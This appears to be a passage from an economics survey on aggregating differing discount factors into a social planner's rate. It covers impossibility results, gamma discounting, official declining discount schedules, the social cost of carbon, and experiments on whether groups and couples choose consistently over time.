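The planner would give up 10 units to avoid something both partners want. Their agreement is not spurious in Billot and Qu's sense, because it holds under every exchange of discount factors. Billot and Qu defend the limit by treating each period as a generation and assuming that society directly weighs only one generation against the next. That defense does not justify ignoring agreements about later periods when the decision concerns a couple's savings.

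The choice of periods is also somewhat arbitrary. Billot and Qu show that any later period can replace the second one. If the planner had to respect agreements about the present and the tenth period after it, equal weights would give a constant discount factor of 0.747.

Billot and Qu don't think a constant discount factor is always desirable. They compare a policy that brings 1 unit now and a loss of 100 after ten periods with one that brings 1.1 units now and a loss of 0.4 in the next period. A planner with a constant factor of 0.5 narrowly prefers the policy with the distant loss. If the planner also multiplies everything after the present by 0.8, it prefers the other policy, and Billot and Qu take this as a sign that present bias can help society avoid distant disasters. But the extra 0.8 also reduces the weight on the disaster. The planner switches only because the 0.8 reduces the weight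 on the other policy's loss of 0.4 too.

### Everyone's tastes and one person's patience

Hayashi and Lombardi use nearly the same test as Billot and Qu but keep stationarity over whole streams. Their consensus Pareto condition requires the planner to prefer one stream to another if everyone would be better off with it, whichever person's discount factor is used. They show that if all the discount factors differ and people's tastes are linearly independent, the planner's instantaneous utility function can be any weighted average of people's functions, but the planner's discount factor must be one person's. Billot and Qu describe a stationary planner as dictatorial whenever their condition covers three or more periods, but Hayashi and Lombardi's result shows that one person need dictate only the planner's patience.

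They then ask whose discount factor a fair rule would choose. Suppose the rule ignores people's names, and a tiny change in preferences never makes its result jump. It must weight everyone's tastes equally, once utilities are on a common scale, and always pick the discount factor at the same position in the ranking. Among five people, it could always use the median factor, the highest factor or the second lowest. It can't switch between positions, because the planner's factor would jump. It also can't use the average, because the average is usually nobody's discount factor.

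For Constantine and Patience, the planner must use a discount factor of 0.5 or 0.8, so it accepts every plan that both of them want. This is an advantage over Billot and Qu's constant factor of 0.65, which gives both partners some influence over how patient the planner is but overrides agreements between people with the same tastes. Ana and Bob's planner must use 0.1 or 0.99, and favors having the child either way.

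### Should anyone overrule Ana and Bob?

The case for exchanging discount factors depends on whether patience is like a belief, which someone else may be better placed to judge, or like a taste. Critics of Hayashi and Lombardi's approach can object that when people's beliefs differ, someone must be wrong, while no discount factor is wrong. Hayashi and Lombardi answer that in Savage's theory, a belief is just part of a description of how someone chooses, so we can't call it wrong either. They claim only that we can question how far people are responsible for their beliefs or their discount factors, not that the two cases are the same.

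Their answer overlooks an important difference between the traditionalists and Bob. The traditionalists could learn that the bridge will destroy their way of life, and would then oppose it, but Bob already knows everything about the child that Ana knows and still cares little about the later years. The exchange shows what Bob would want if he were patient, which seems a weak reason to give him a child he doesn't want.

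A better argument is based on Bob's own later point of view. In the second period he would value an adult child at 18 units, whereas Ana would lose only 2. If Intergenerational Pareto treats people's later selves as separate people, it would for this reason free the planner from the couple's agreement, without adding hypothetical people. But Ana and Bob also have a claim to decide for themselves. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto condition, which concerns preferences, from the democratic principle that people's decisions should take effect. So a planner may doubt the couple's reasons and still have no right to overrule their decision.

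Overriding agreement is more defensible for a public project, especially when people's discount factors partly reflect beliefs about whether its benefits will ever arrive. But people's agreement can be unreliable even when they share both beliefs and tastes. In Mongin's example, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, see only their own and put it back. Both then tell an observer that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Only someone who drew a white ball would think so, so the observer should conclude that both drew white and the total is even, the opposite of what they believe. If the two people told each other their opinions, they would change their minds too, so a planner should let people share what they know before relying on their agreement.

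### A reward that arrives on an uncertain date

For some choices, the planner can respect every agreement and remain stationary if it gives up expected discounted utility. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) study time lotteries, which pay a single reward on a random date. A company chooses between time lotteries when it can fund only one of several projects and does not know how long each would take.

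Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether Constantine and Patience get a reward now or after ten periods. Constantine multiplies the reward's utility by ½(1 + 0.5¹⁰), or about 0.500, so he finds the lottery exactly as good as a sure delay of 1.00 period. This sure delay is his certainty equivalent. Patience multiplies the reward's utility by 0.554, so her certainty equivalent is 2.65 periods.

If the planner also maximises expected discounted utility, the impossibility returns. Mu and colleagues show that when people's discount rates all differ, such a planner satisfies the Pareto condition only by following one person. They avoid this by averaging people's certainty equivalents. When people maximise expected discounted utility themselves, this amounts to multiplying their values together instead of adding them:

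V = V₁^λ₁ × V₂^λ₂ × … × Vₙ^λₙ,

where Vᵢ is person i's expected discounted utility from the reward, and the λs are weights. With weights of one half, the planner takes the square root of the product of the couple's values. The planner's multiplier for the lottery is √(0.500 × 0.554) = 0.526, and the certainty equivalent is 1.40 periods. This lies nearer to Constantine's because each certainty equivalent counts in proportion to the person's weight times their continuous discount rate, −ln δ, and his rate is higher.

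This rule satisfies the Pareto condition because raising both partners' values raises their product. It is stationary because delaying every option by one period multiplies Constantine's values by 0.5 and Patience's by 0.8, which multiplies each product by 0.4 and leaves the ranking unchanged. A random delay also leaves the ranking unchanged, as long as it is independent of the dates in the options.

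Mu and colleagues prove that if people share a utility function that takes arbitrarily small or arbitrarily large values, a planner whose preferences are stationary in this broader sense must average certainty equivalents in this way. If people have different tastes, the planner can still multiply their values, but may also be able to combine their tastes in other ways.

The planner never overrides Constantine and Patience when they agree on a particular choice, but does violate independence, the main condition behind expected utility, which they both obey. The planner is indifferent between the lottery above, which Constantine prefers, and a sure delay of 1.40 periods, which Patience prefers. But a coin toss between the two has a multiplier of 0.532, so the planner prefers the toss to either option. Once the coin had landed, the planner would want to toss it again, as would a planner who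 shares Diamond's taste for fair lotteries.

Mu and colleagues describe the problem as a limit on consistency over time. Suppose a traveller will have to choose between a train and a flight on a day that is not yet known. A planner who would make the same choice on every possible day would also make it in advance if the day doesn't affect either journey time, but might not if some days bring delays. To rule out this inconsistency, the planner must have a single certainty equivalent of the kind one discount rate produces, and so can't average Constantine's with Patience's.

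How much this matters depends on how attractive expected discounted utility is. That theory implies that people always prefer a random date to a sure date with the same average delay. Mu and colleagues cite experiments in which some people seek this kind of risk and others avoid it, and the same person may do both. Someone could reasonably prefer a sure wait of one day to a 99 per cent chance of getting the reward at once and a 1 per cent chance of waiting 100 days. The same person could also prefer a 1 per cent chance of getting it at once and a 99 per cent chance of waiting 100 days to a sure wait of 99 days. The wider class of preferences that Mu and colleagues study allows both choices.

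### A single reward on a known date

When the date is certain, multiplying the values of Constantine and Patience gives a constant discount factor of √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.632, the geometric mean of their factors. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, reach the same rule by another route. They suppose that people have the same instantaneous utility function but may discount in any pattern, provided that nobody gives more weight to a later date than to an earlier one. A rule that turns their discount functions into the planner's must be a geometric mean, possibly with unequal weights, if it meets three conditions:

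- It respects people's agreement about single dated rewards, including when some people are indifferent.
- Its comparison of two dates depends only on how people compare those dates.
- If people reconsider after some time has passed, with discount functions that keep to their original plans, applying the rule again also keeps to the planner's original plan.

Adding the couple's utilities violates the last condition, because their joint discount factor between the second and third periods falls from 0.685 to 0.65 once the second period arrives.

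A planner could avoid this by averaging people's factors separately for each period, which gives 0.65 every period for Constantine and Patience, and multiplying the averages. But this rule violates the condition about comparing dates. Suppose Constantine's factor were 0.25 over the first period and 1 over the second, instead of 0.5 over each. He would still give utility two periods ahead a weight of 0.25, but the planner's weight on it would rise from 0.65² = 0.4225 to 0.525 × 0.9 = 0.4725. The geometric mean gives √(0.25 × 0.64) = 0.4 in both cases. For the same reason, the geometric mean gives the same weights whether the planner counts in months or years.

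The geometric mean adds no present bias, but it keeps some of the bias people already have. If one person multiplies everything after the present by an extra 0.81 and the other does not, a planner who weights them equally multiplies it by an extra 0.9.

With single dated rewards, a planner who uses the geometric mean never overrides the couple's agreement. But if the planner applies the factor of 0.632 to streams, the couple's three-period plan is worth 41.25 − 82.22 + 40 = −0.97, so the planner would reject it even though both of them want it. Chambers and colleagues therefore apply their Pareto condition only to single rewards. The rule suits a couple who can cash in an investment once, but not one who must decide how much to spend every year.

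## Economists who disagree about the discount rate

Taking the geometric mean of several exponential discount functions is equivalent to averaging their discount rates. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Martin Weitzman instead averaged the discount functions, using the opinions of 2,160 economists. The difference between the two methods is very large over a century. He found that even if each economist believes in a constant rate, their disagreement makes society's rate fall with delay.

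Weitzman asked the economists by email which real interest rate they would use to discount the costs and benefits of projects to address climate change. The answers ranged from −3 to 27 per cent, with a mean of about 4 per cent, a median of 3 per cent and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. These rates apply to inflation-adjusted money, not to utility, so they also reflect how rich the economists expect people to become.

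### From the answers to a falling rate

The answers closely follow a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has a long tail of high values. The share of economists who favour a rate r is proportional to r^(α−1)e^(−βr), where we choose α and β to fit the data. The distribution has mean μ = α/β and variance σ² = α/β².

An economist with a constant rate r gives money t years ahead a weight of e^(−rt). Multiplying the share above by this weight only replaces β with β + t, so the average weight has a simple form:

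D(t) = (β/(β + t))^α.

The rate at which D falls at time t is

R(t) = −D′(t)/D(t) = α/(β + t) = μ/(1 + tσ²/μ).

With a mean of 4 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, σ²/μ is 0.0009/0.04 = 0.0225. The rate after a century is then 4/(1 + 100 × 0.0225) = 4/3.25, or about 1.2 per cent.

| Years from now | Rate at that date | Value today of $1,000 | Value at a constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
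| 0 | 4.0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 | 3.3% | $697 | $670 |
| 50 | 1.9% | $262 | $135 |
| 100 | 1.2% | $123 | $18 |
| 200 | 0.7% | $48 | $0.34 |

The rate in year 100 is lower than the average rate over the century, which is 2.1 per cent. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, fit Weitzman's data slightly differently and get a century average of 2.41 per cent.

Averaging economists' weights on the future gives a different result from averaging their discount rates. Suppose one economist favours a rate of 1 per cent and another favours 7 per cent. They value $100 of damage a century from now at $36.79 and $0.09, which average to $18.44. Discounting at their average rate of 4 per cent would give $1.83. The second economist's figure is almost zero but can't be negative, so the average is still about half of the first economist's figure. The couple's joint discount factor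 approached Patience's for the same reason.

The method is very sensitive to the lowest answers. Freeman and Groom fit the gamma distribution to the positive answers only, which leaves out anyone who answered −3 per cent. At that rate, $1 of damage in 200 years counts as about $403 today. One such answer among 2,160 economists would add $0.19 to the average, about four times the $0.05 average that the gamma distribution gives.

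### What the economists disagreed about

Many economists calculate the discount rate on money with a rule that goes back to Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg.

Here ρ is the discount rate on utility, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Three economists could all answer 5 per cent for different reasons:

| | ρ | η | g | r |
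|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is impatient | 3% | 1 | 2% | 5% |
| Objects to poorer people paying for richer ones | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% |
| Expects fast growth | 1% | 1 | 4% | 5% |

The aggregation theorems concern rankings of streams, so they apply if the economists differ in their own preferences and will all live with the result. A planner who respects every preference they all share must then follow a single degree of patience or give up discounting utility at a constant rate. But 2,160 economists are a small and unusual part of the population that climate change will affect, so there is little reason to consult only them if the question is about preferences.

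The mathematics also applies if the answers express ethical views about how society should treat later generations, because each view still ranks streams. But a planner then needs a different defence of the Pareto condition. The planner can't say that it gives people what they want for themselves, and has to explain why the ethical judgements economists share should be binding.

Freeman and Groom think there is no uncontentious way to combine ethical views. In one model they discuss, by Jouini and colleagues, the experts trade with one another. The model supports Weitzman's simple average only if initial wealth multiplied by the rate of impatience is the same for every expert. If the experts instead have equal wealth, one with a rate of 7 per cent gets seven times the weight of one with a rate of 1 per cent, much as rescaling Constantine's and Patience's totals moved weight towards Constantine.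 If consumption is not growing, this weighting lowers the two economists' combined valuation of the $100 of damage from $18.44 to $4.68.

The theorems do not apply if the economists are forecasting one true rate, such as the average return on government bonds over the next century. They might all want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. The planner then has to combine evidence, and each additional expert makes the combined forecast more precise. If n experts make independent and unbiased forecasts, Freeman and Groom's formula for the average rate over H years is approximately

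mean forecast − σ²H/(2n).

With 2,160 independent forecasts, disagreement would lower the discount rate over a century by only 0.002 percentage points. Economists read the same papers, so their errors are not independent. But even if the whole survey contained only as much information as 12 independent forecasts, the rate would fall from 4 to about 3.6 per cent. Freeman and Groom find that treating the answers as ethical views makes the estimated damage from carbon emissions three times as high as treating them as 12 independent forecasts.

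Respondents could have taken Weitzman's question as a request for a market forecast, because it uses the term "interest rate", or for an ethical judgment, because it concerns climate change. He also invited "gut feeling" answers, so many respondents may not have separated the two.

### A survey of specialists

In a later survey, *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked economists about the components of the discount rate separately. They contacted 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals, and in 2014 they received 185 sets of numerical answers.

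| | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate on utility, ρ | 1.10% | 0.50% | 1.47 |
| Loss of value with wealth, η | 1.35 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Growth, g | 1.70% | 1.60% | 0.91 |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.27% | 2% | 1.62 |

Putting the average answers into Ramsey's rule gives 1.10 + 1.35 × 1.70 = 3.4 per cent, well above the average recommendation. Most of the experts did not follow the simple rule, and many mentioned factors it omits, such as uncertainty about growth and the increasing scarcity of natural goods.

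The experts also disagreed about ρ, the rate at which to discount utility. The most common answer was zero, but some were as high as 8 per cent. The impossibility theorem applies most directly to this disagreement. Applying Weitzman's formula to these answers gives a rate on utility that falls from 1.1 to about 0.4 per cent after a century. Applying it to the discount rates the experts recommended gives a fall from 2.27 to 1.05 per cent. The rates from the two surveys differ by almost two percentage points for the present, but by less than 0.2 points for a century from now, because Weitzman's respondents disagreed more, so his rate falls faster.

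The survey does not show whether the experts' answers are ethical views or forecasts. Eighty per cent of the experts thought that both ethics and forecasts mattered, and on average they gave ethics a weight of 62 per cent. An expert who relied only on forecasts would typically recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than one who relied only on ethics.

Drupp and colleagues also asked each expert for the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. For more than three-quarters of them, that range included 2 per cent. A government could therefore use a constant 2 per cent with little opposition from specialists, although it would still be following a single degree of patience.

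### The effect on the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage caused by emitting one more tonne of carbon. In *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, Dong, Tol and Wang (2025) calculate how much disagreement about the discount rate adds to it. With Weitzman's data, a constant rate of 3.94 per cent gives $27.3 per tonne and gamma discounting gives $46.5, an increase of 70 per cent.

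Dong and colleagues then use survey data on 79,273 people in 76 countries to estimate each person's ρ and η. Someone with the average values of both would put the cost at $5.4. Calculating the cost for each person and averaging the results gives $30.5, or about $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In other versions of the calculation, averaging people's costs instead of their preferences raises the figure by a factor of 2.7 to 195.

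The average is more than five times the cost for average preferences because a minority of very patient people have very high figures. The median is $7, and 77 per cent of people are below the average. If people voted on a carbon price and each preferred prices closer to their own figure, the result would be $7. Averaging the dollar amounts therefore gives patient people far more influence over the price than a vote would.

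These figures depend on the strong assumption that people who are impatient in their own lives are also impatient about public policy over centuries. Dong and colleagues cannot test this assumption. The survey questions were about people's private choices, and the numerical ones compared money now with money in a year. Dong and colleagues rescale the answers to match the range in the survey by Drupp and colleagues.

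### Planners who might change their minds

Averaging treats each economist's opinion as fixed. In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, Millner (2020) instead studies planners who admit that their own ethical views may change. Each planner still uses their current standards to recommend a plan, but evaluates the future partly by standards they may hold later.

Suppose Constantine and Patience advise a government, and each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of holding the other's view in the next period. They have the same instantaneous utility function u. If C and P are their values for a stream now, and C′ and P′ are the values they would give to the rest of it in the next period, then

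C = u(c₀) + 0.5 × (0.9C′ + 0.1P′),

P = u(c₀) + 0.8 × (0.1C′ + 0.9P′).

Constantine gives utility one period ahead a weight of 0.5. For utility two periods ahead, he has to consider that he may have become more patient by the next period, so the weight is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.265, instead of 0.25. His discount factor over the second period is therefore 0.265/0.5 = 0.53. Each further period gives both planners another chance to change their views, and their factors converge:

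| Discount factor over the | Constantine | Patience |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Second period | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Third period | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Fifth period | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Tenth period | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Distant future | 0.734 | 0.734 |

Both planners end up with the same rate because they value the distant future only through a long chain of possible later views, and this chain becomes nearly the same whichever view they start with. Millner proves this for any number of planners, even if their utility functions differ, in *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, an earlier version of the paper. In that version, the weights represent respect for other people's later opinions instead of doubt about one's own.

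The common rate mixes the planners' views, whereas adding up fixed utilities leads to the most patient person's 0.8. The mixture depends on how likely the planners are to change. If the chance is one half, the long-run factor is 0.65. If it is 1 per cent, the factor is 0.792, and it approaches 0.8 as the chance approaches zero. Even a small chance of becoming patient eventually dominates, as even a small weight on Patience did when the couple added up their utilities.

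Planners who agree on the long-run rate can still disagree about the value of a distant project. Patience always gives utility in the distant future about 5.7 times as much weight as Constantine does, because the total discount includes the early years, when their rates differ. But Jaakkola and Millner (2022), in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, find that admitting a possible change of view once every 40 years shrinks the range of recommended social costs of carbon by a factor of 4.6.

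Neither planner is stationary, since Constantine's discount factor rises with delay and Patience's falls. It is also debatable whether a planner should defer to a view she might hold later. Patience has good reason to defer if she expects better arguments to change her mind, but not if she expects pressure from voters to make her impatient.

### A declining official rate

Britain introduced a declining schedule of discount rates for public projects in 2003, and France, Norway and Denmark later adopted schedules of their own. The British rates apply to money, and officials count the years from the date of the appraisal. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) set out the schedule that applied in February 2026. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, recommended lower rates:

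| Years from now | February 2026 | Review's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3% |
| 31–75 | 3% | 2.5% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |

Freeman and Groom's review starts from Ramsey's rule, with 0.5 per cent for impatience and 1.25 × 1.5 per cent for growth. It subtracts 0.5 percentage points for the possibility of economic disasters, which gives 1.875 per cent. After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidelines, they settle on 2 per cent and add 1 percentage point because most projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well. According to the University of York (2026), the government has cut the headline rate to 3 per cent. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

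The schedule declines because of uncertainty about growth, not because officials average the patience of different citizens. The review's allowance for impatience stays at 0.5 per cent. But a declining schedule can still lead a government to reverse its plans. Suppose the government could build a flood barrier in year 30 for £100 million, which would prevent £225 million of damage in year 60. Today, the recommended schedule sets a rate of 2.5 per cent between those years, so the benefit would be worth £107 million in year 30 and the government plans to build. When year 30 arrives, the rate for the next 30 years is 3 per cent, so the benefit is worth only £93 million and the government cancels the barrier.

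If officials have learned nothing in the meantime, this is the same reversal that Constantine and Patience faced. But the discount rate declines because they expect to learn something. If growth has been weak by year 30 and the appropriate rate is 2 per cent, the benefit will be worth £124 million and they should build. If growth has been strong and the rate is still 3 per cent, they should not. A government that waits for this information is consistent as long as it updates the schedule instead of automatically starting again at 3 per cent. Regular reviews therefore help, but they would not remove reversals caused by averaging different ethical views, because time does not resolve those differences.

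Reviews also change the apparent cost of existing commitments. In UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), an opposition member asked how the new rate affected the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius. The minister replied that the payments, forecast at £101 million a year in today's money, had not changed and that only the rate officials use to calculate their present value had. A level payment of that size for 99 years is worth about £2.9 billion under the February schedule and £3.3 billion under the recommended one. The same revision could make a rejected project acceptable, or the reverse, as could replacing one constant rate with another.

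## Sixty planners in a laboratory, and real groups and households

To see how real people behave as planners, Jackson and Yariv recruited 60 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had them choose payments for groups whose members differed in patience. Nearly all of them changed their preference between some pairs of payments when both were delayed. Studies of groups that decide for themselves and of couples' purchases have found more mixed results.

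### Coloured tokens instead of waiting

Jackson and Yariv did not ask participants to wait for payment. A person who expects money next month can spend savings today, so a delayed payment need not delay consumption. Students also tend to be unsure how much cash they will need in a few weeks. And if the participants had been present-biased, it would have been hard to tell whether a group's reversals came from its members' own bias or from combining their preferences.

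The experimenters assigned each group member a discount factor, δ. Blue, red and grey tokens stood for consumption in three successive periods. A member could exchange a blue token for 1 cent, a red one for δ cents and a grey one for δ² cents. With a δ of 0.9, the tokens were worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81 cents. The cash value of a bundle of tokens therefore equalled the discounted value of the consumption stream it represented.

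Each participant made 38 choices between two sets of payments to Members 1, 2 and 3 of a group. After every choice, the computer paired participants at random and gave each one of the three roles, and they received what their partner had chosen for that role. Participants' choices therefore never affected their own earnings, which averaged $39 plus a $5 fee. The main sessions showed only the cash values, to avoid mistakes in arithmetic. In extra sessions, participants saw the tokens and discount factors instead, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions.

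### Discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9

In one pair of choices, Member 1's discount factor was 0.2 and Member 2's was 0.9. The payments, in cents, were as follows.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 blue tokens | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 red tokens | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 red tokens | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 grey tokens | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

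The participants chose between 105 blue and 160 red tokens, and separately between 105 red and 160 grey tokens. The second choice delayed both rewards by one period. A planner who adds up the payments takes the 105 when it is paid immediately and the 160 when both rewards are delayed, just as Constantine and Patience switched from 10 units to 15. More than a third of the participants switched in this way. Someone who always followed Member 1 would take the 105 both times, and someone who always followed Member 2 would take the 160 both times.

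Two more pairs of choices repeated the test with different starting wealth for Members 1 and 2. Over the three pairs, 75 per cent of participants were present-biased. One participant, less than 2 per cent, was consistent throughout, and the rest were biased towards the future or reversed in both directions. Jackson and Yariv give the same proportions in the 2014 publication. Carelessness does not explain these results, because a planner who tossed a coin for every choice would be consistent in all three pairs one time in eight, which would give seven or eight consistent planners among the sixty instead of one.

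### Total payments and inequality

Jackson and Yariv describe the planners' choices with a formula that balances the total against how unequal the payments are:

a × (sum of payments) − (1 − a) × (standard deviation of payments),

where a lies between 0 and 1. A planner with a = 1 is a pure utilitarian, who cares only about the total.

In the choice without delay, the 105 has both the higher total and the smaller standard deviation, and 75 per cent of participants took it. In the delayed choice, the 160 raises the total by 20 cents and the standard deviation by about 19, so a planner takes it only if a is above roughly one half. The single value of a that best describes all participants is 0.75. A planner with this value gives up a cent of the total only if that reduces the standard deviation by more than three cents. This planner therefore takes the 105 without delay and the 160 with delay,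 and so is still present-biased. A planner who cares much more about equality takes the 105 both times and looks consistent in this pair of choices.

With that single value, the formula correctly predicts about 72 per cent of choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Giving each participant their own value raises the figure to 82 per cent. Roughly a third of participants acted as pure utilitarians. Most of the others gave equality a small weight, and more than three-quarters of all participants had a value of 0.7 or higher. Between 15 and 25 per cent cared mainly about equality, and the formula predicts their choices less well. Few seem to have cared specifically about the worst-off member. When one option had both the higher total and the smaller spread, only about 4 per cent of participants' choices depended on whether it was also better for the worst-off member.

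### What the token experiment can't show

Participants in the main sessions could make present-biased choices without thinking about time. They saw payments to three people, and anyone who preferred the larger total made the reversal automatically. The experiment therefore shows that most people consider how much each member stands to gain or lose. The present bias follows from adding up discounted utilities. The experiment does not show whether a planner would behave the same way with rewards that really arrive weeks apart.

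The planners also had no stake in their choices. This removed self-interest, which is useful for studying impartial judgement, but it meant they lost nothing by choosing carelessly. Husbands, wives and legislators have their own preferences among the plans, and they have to decide with people who disagree.

Jackson and Yariv say the results are in line with their impossibility theorem. But each pair of choices compares single dated rewards, and for these a planner can use a constant discount factor between the members' own without overriding a choice they all agree on. Only one participant planned this way, though the others could have done so without making anyone a dictator. The results are good evidence that people who weigh up everyone's payments become present-biased, as the proposition about adding utilities predicts, but they don't show that this bias was unavoidable.

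Millner and Heal object that these choices test only stationarity, because every planner made every choice from the same starting point. To test time consistency, an experimenter would ask the planner to choose between two streams, give the group its first-period tokens, and then ask the planner to choose again between what remains of the two streams.

### Groups that voted on real delays

Experimenters in Rennes did ask the same people again. Denant-Boèmont, Diecidue and L'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, brought 60 participants to three sessions, four weeks apart. They asked how much money at an early date would be as good as €100 at a later one. In the first session, one question compared the next day with a date four weeks later, and another compared dates about four and eight weeks away. The second session repeated the question about the second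 pair of dates, the first of which was now only a day away. As with Halevy's questions, comparing answers within one session tests stationarity, and comparing answers about the same dates across sessions tests time consistency.

In every session, each participant had a one-in-five chance of receiving the money for one of their choices. The French Treasury guaranteed the payments and made them by bank transfer, never sooner than the next day.

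The participants also answered the same questions in 12 groups of five, with €500 to share equally. Before deciding, each group held four anonymous straw polls in which everyone could see the amounts the others proposed. Each member then voted for an amount, and the median became the group's decision.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that accepted nothing less than the full amount | 42% | 81% |
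| Impatience that was constant with delay | 27% | 92% |
| Impatience that fell with delay | 58% | 0% |
| Impatience that rose with delay | 15% | 8% |

The individuals violated stationarity and time consistency on some measures. Their answers about the same dates changed by 2 to 3 per cent on average between sessions. The groups' answers changed by less than 1 per cent, and none of their deviations was statistically significant. With only 12 groups, a small deviation would have been hard to detect, but the groups were no less consistent than their members.

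Most of the groups were consistent because they were extremely patient. A group that insists on the full €500 at every date has a discount factor of 1, so neither a delay nor the passage of time can change its answer. It applies a single discount factor throughout, which the impossibility theorem allows.

Groups held out for the full amount in 81 per cent of decisions. If the vote had simply selected the median private preference, randomly formed groups would have done so in about 36 per cent. The group's decision was more patient than a member's private answer in 54 per cent of cases and less patient in 8 per cent. For 78 per cent of the patient participants, the group followed their private preference in more than four of its six decisions, but this was true of none of the impatient participants. The straw polls apparently led impatient members to vote for patient amounts, whereas the theorems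 take everyone's preferences as given.

Denant-Boèmont and colleagues also combined the members' private answers to calculate what a utilitarian planner would have chosen. In the nine groups with complete data, this planner violated both stationarity and time consistency on some of the measures. Part of the inconsistency came from the members themselves, so aggregation didn't cause all of it. But the same people made consistent choices when they talked and voted as a group.

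People who sign up for three sessions over eight weeks may be unusually good at keeping to plans, and guaranteed bank transfers may have made waiting easier. Both factors would affect the individual answers too, so they do not obviously explain the difference between individuals and groups. The published version of the study (2016) adds evidence that the groups' patience did not come only from answering repeatedly or from choosing for others. *Collective intertemporal decisions and heterogeneity in groups* (2021), by Glätzle-Rützler, Lergetporer and Sutter, traces a similar increase in patience to groups with at least one member who has a lot to gain from waiting.

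### Pairs of health workers

Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, found the opposite for decisions about work instead of money. They asked 425 female community health workers in Pakistan to divide household visits between two days, one week apart. The workers normally made these visits as part of their job, to collect data on family planning. At an exchange rate of 0.8, for example, each visit on the earlier day reduced the number due on the later day by 0.8.

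The workers made these decisions both alone and in randomly formed pairs, at 15 exchange rates. They decided one week before the earlier day, and again on that day before starting work. One of each worker's 30 decisions then took effect.

When the earlier day arrived, individuals assigned about 9 per cent fewer visits to it than they had when planning a week ahead. Pairs assigned 13 per cent fewer. Since both decisions covered the same two days, this is a direct test of time consistency, and the pairs were less consistent than the individuals.

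Disagreement about discount rates can explain little of this gap. If the members of a pair have weekly discount factors of 0.9 and 1, a large difference, their average factor is 0.95 over the first week and about 0.953 over the second. Adding up their utilities therefore produces almost no present bias over so short a time. Averaging also doesn't magnify the bias the members already have.

Chaudhry and Hussain report that differences in the members' discount rates help explain a pair's present bias, as the theory predicts. But they also find that the more present-biased member has most of the influence on the pair, which seems a more likely source of the extra 4 percentage points.

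They suggest that earlier studies found more consistent groups because those studies used money and groups that had formed on their own, such as married couples. The use of money might explain the results from Rennes, but the type of group can't, because the experimenters there formed the groups at random. The earliest payment in Rennes was also a day away, so nobody had to resist an immediate reward, whereas the health workers were deciding how much to work that same day. The voting rule may matter too, because four patient people can outvote an impatient fifth, while a pair that disagrees has no majority.

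### What Spanish couples bought

Experiments last a few weeks and concern small amounts. In *Consume now or later?*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) instead examined how 2,083 married couples in Spain spent their money over four consecutive quarters between 1985 and 1997. The data cover eight kinds of goods, such as food, clothing, petrol and restaurant meals. For each couple, Adams and colleagues tested whether there was any utility function and discount factor for which the couple's purchases were the best they could afford.

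Purchases of even a single good can fail this test. Suppose a couple faces the following prices, adjusted for interest, and buys the amounts in the third column.

| Quarter | Price | Couple's purchases | Patient partner's share | Impatient partner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

A person with a constant discount factor δ plans to buy more next quarter only if the ratio of next quarter's price to this quarter's is no higher than δ. This couple buys more in the second quarter, when the ratio is 0.95, so δ must be at least 0.95. They buy less in the third, when the ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, so δ can be at most 0.947, and no single factor fits both choices. The purchases are consistent with partners who have factors of 1 and 0.9 and divide the goods as in the last two columns, where the patient partner's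 consumption rises each quarter and the impatient partner's falls.

With eight goods, a computer has to search for suitable values. Adams and colleagues tried quarterly discount factors between 0.9 and 1. A couple can pass the tests by luck, so the researchers also ran them on randomly generated purchases that cost as much as the real ones.

| Model | Couples that pass | Random purchases that pass |
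|---|---|---|
| One discount factor, fixed weights | 14.0% | 15.1% |
| Two discount factors, fixed weights | 97.2% | 40.6% |
| One discount factor, weights change at most once | 62.8% | 66.5% |
| One discount factor, weights change at most twice | 90.7% | 93.0% |
| One discount factor, weights can change every quarter | 98.4% | 98.7% |

A model with one discount factor and fixed weights fits couples' purchases no better than random ones. It does better for 189 people who lived alone, whose pass rate is about 14 percentage points above the random rate. This suggests that couples fail the test because they decide jointly, not because individuals discount inconsistently. Allowing for errors in the recorded prices or quantities hardly improves the model's fit for couples.

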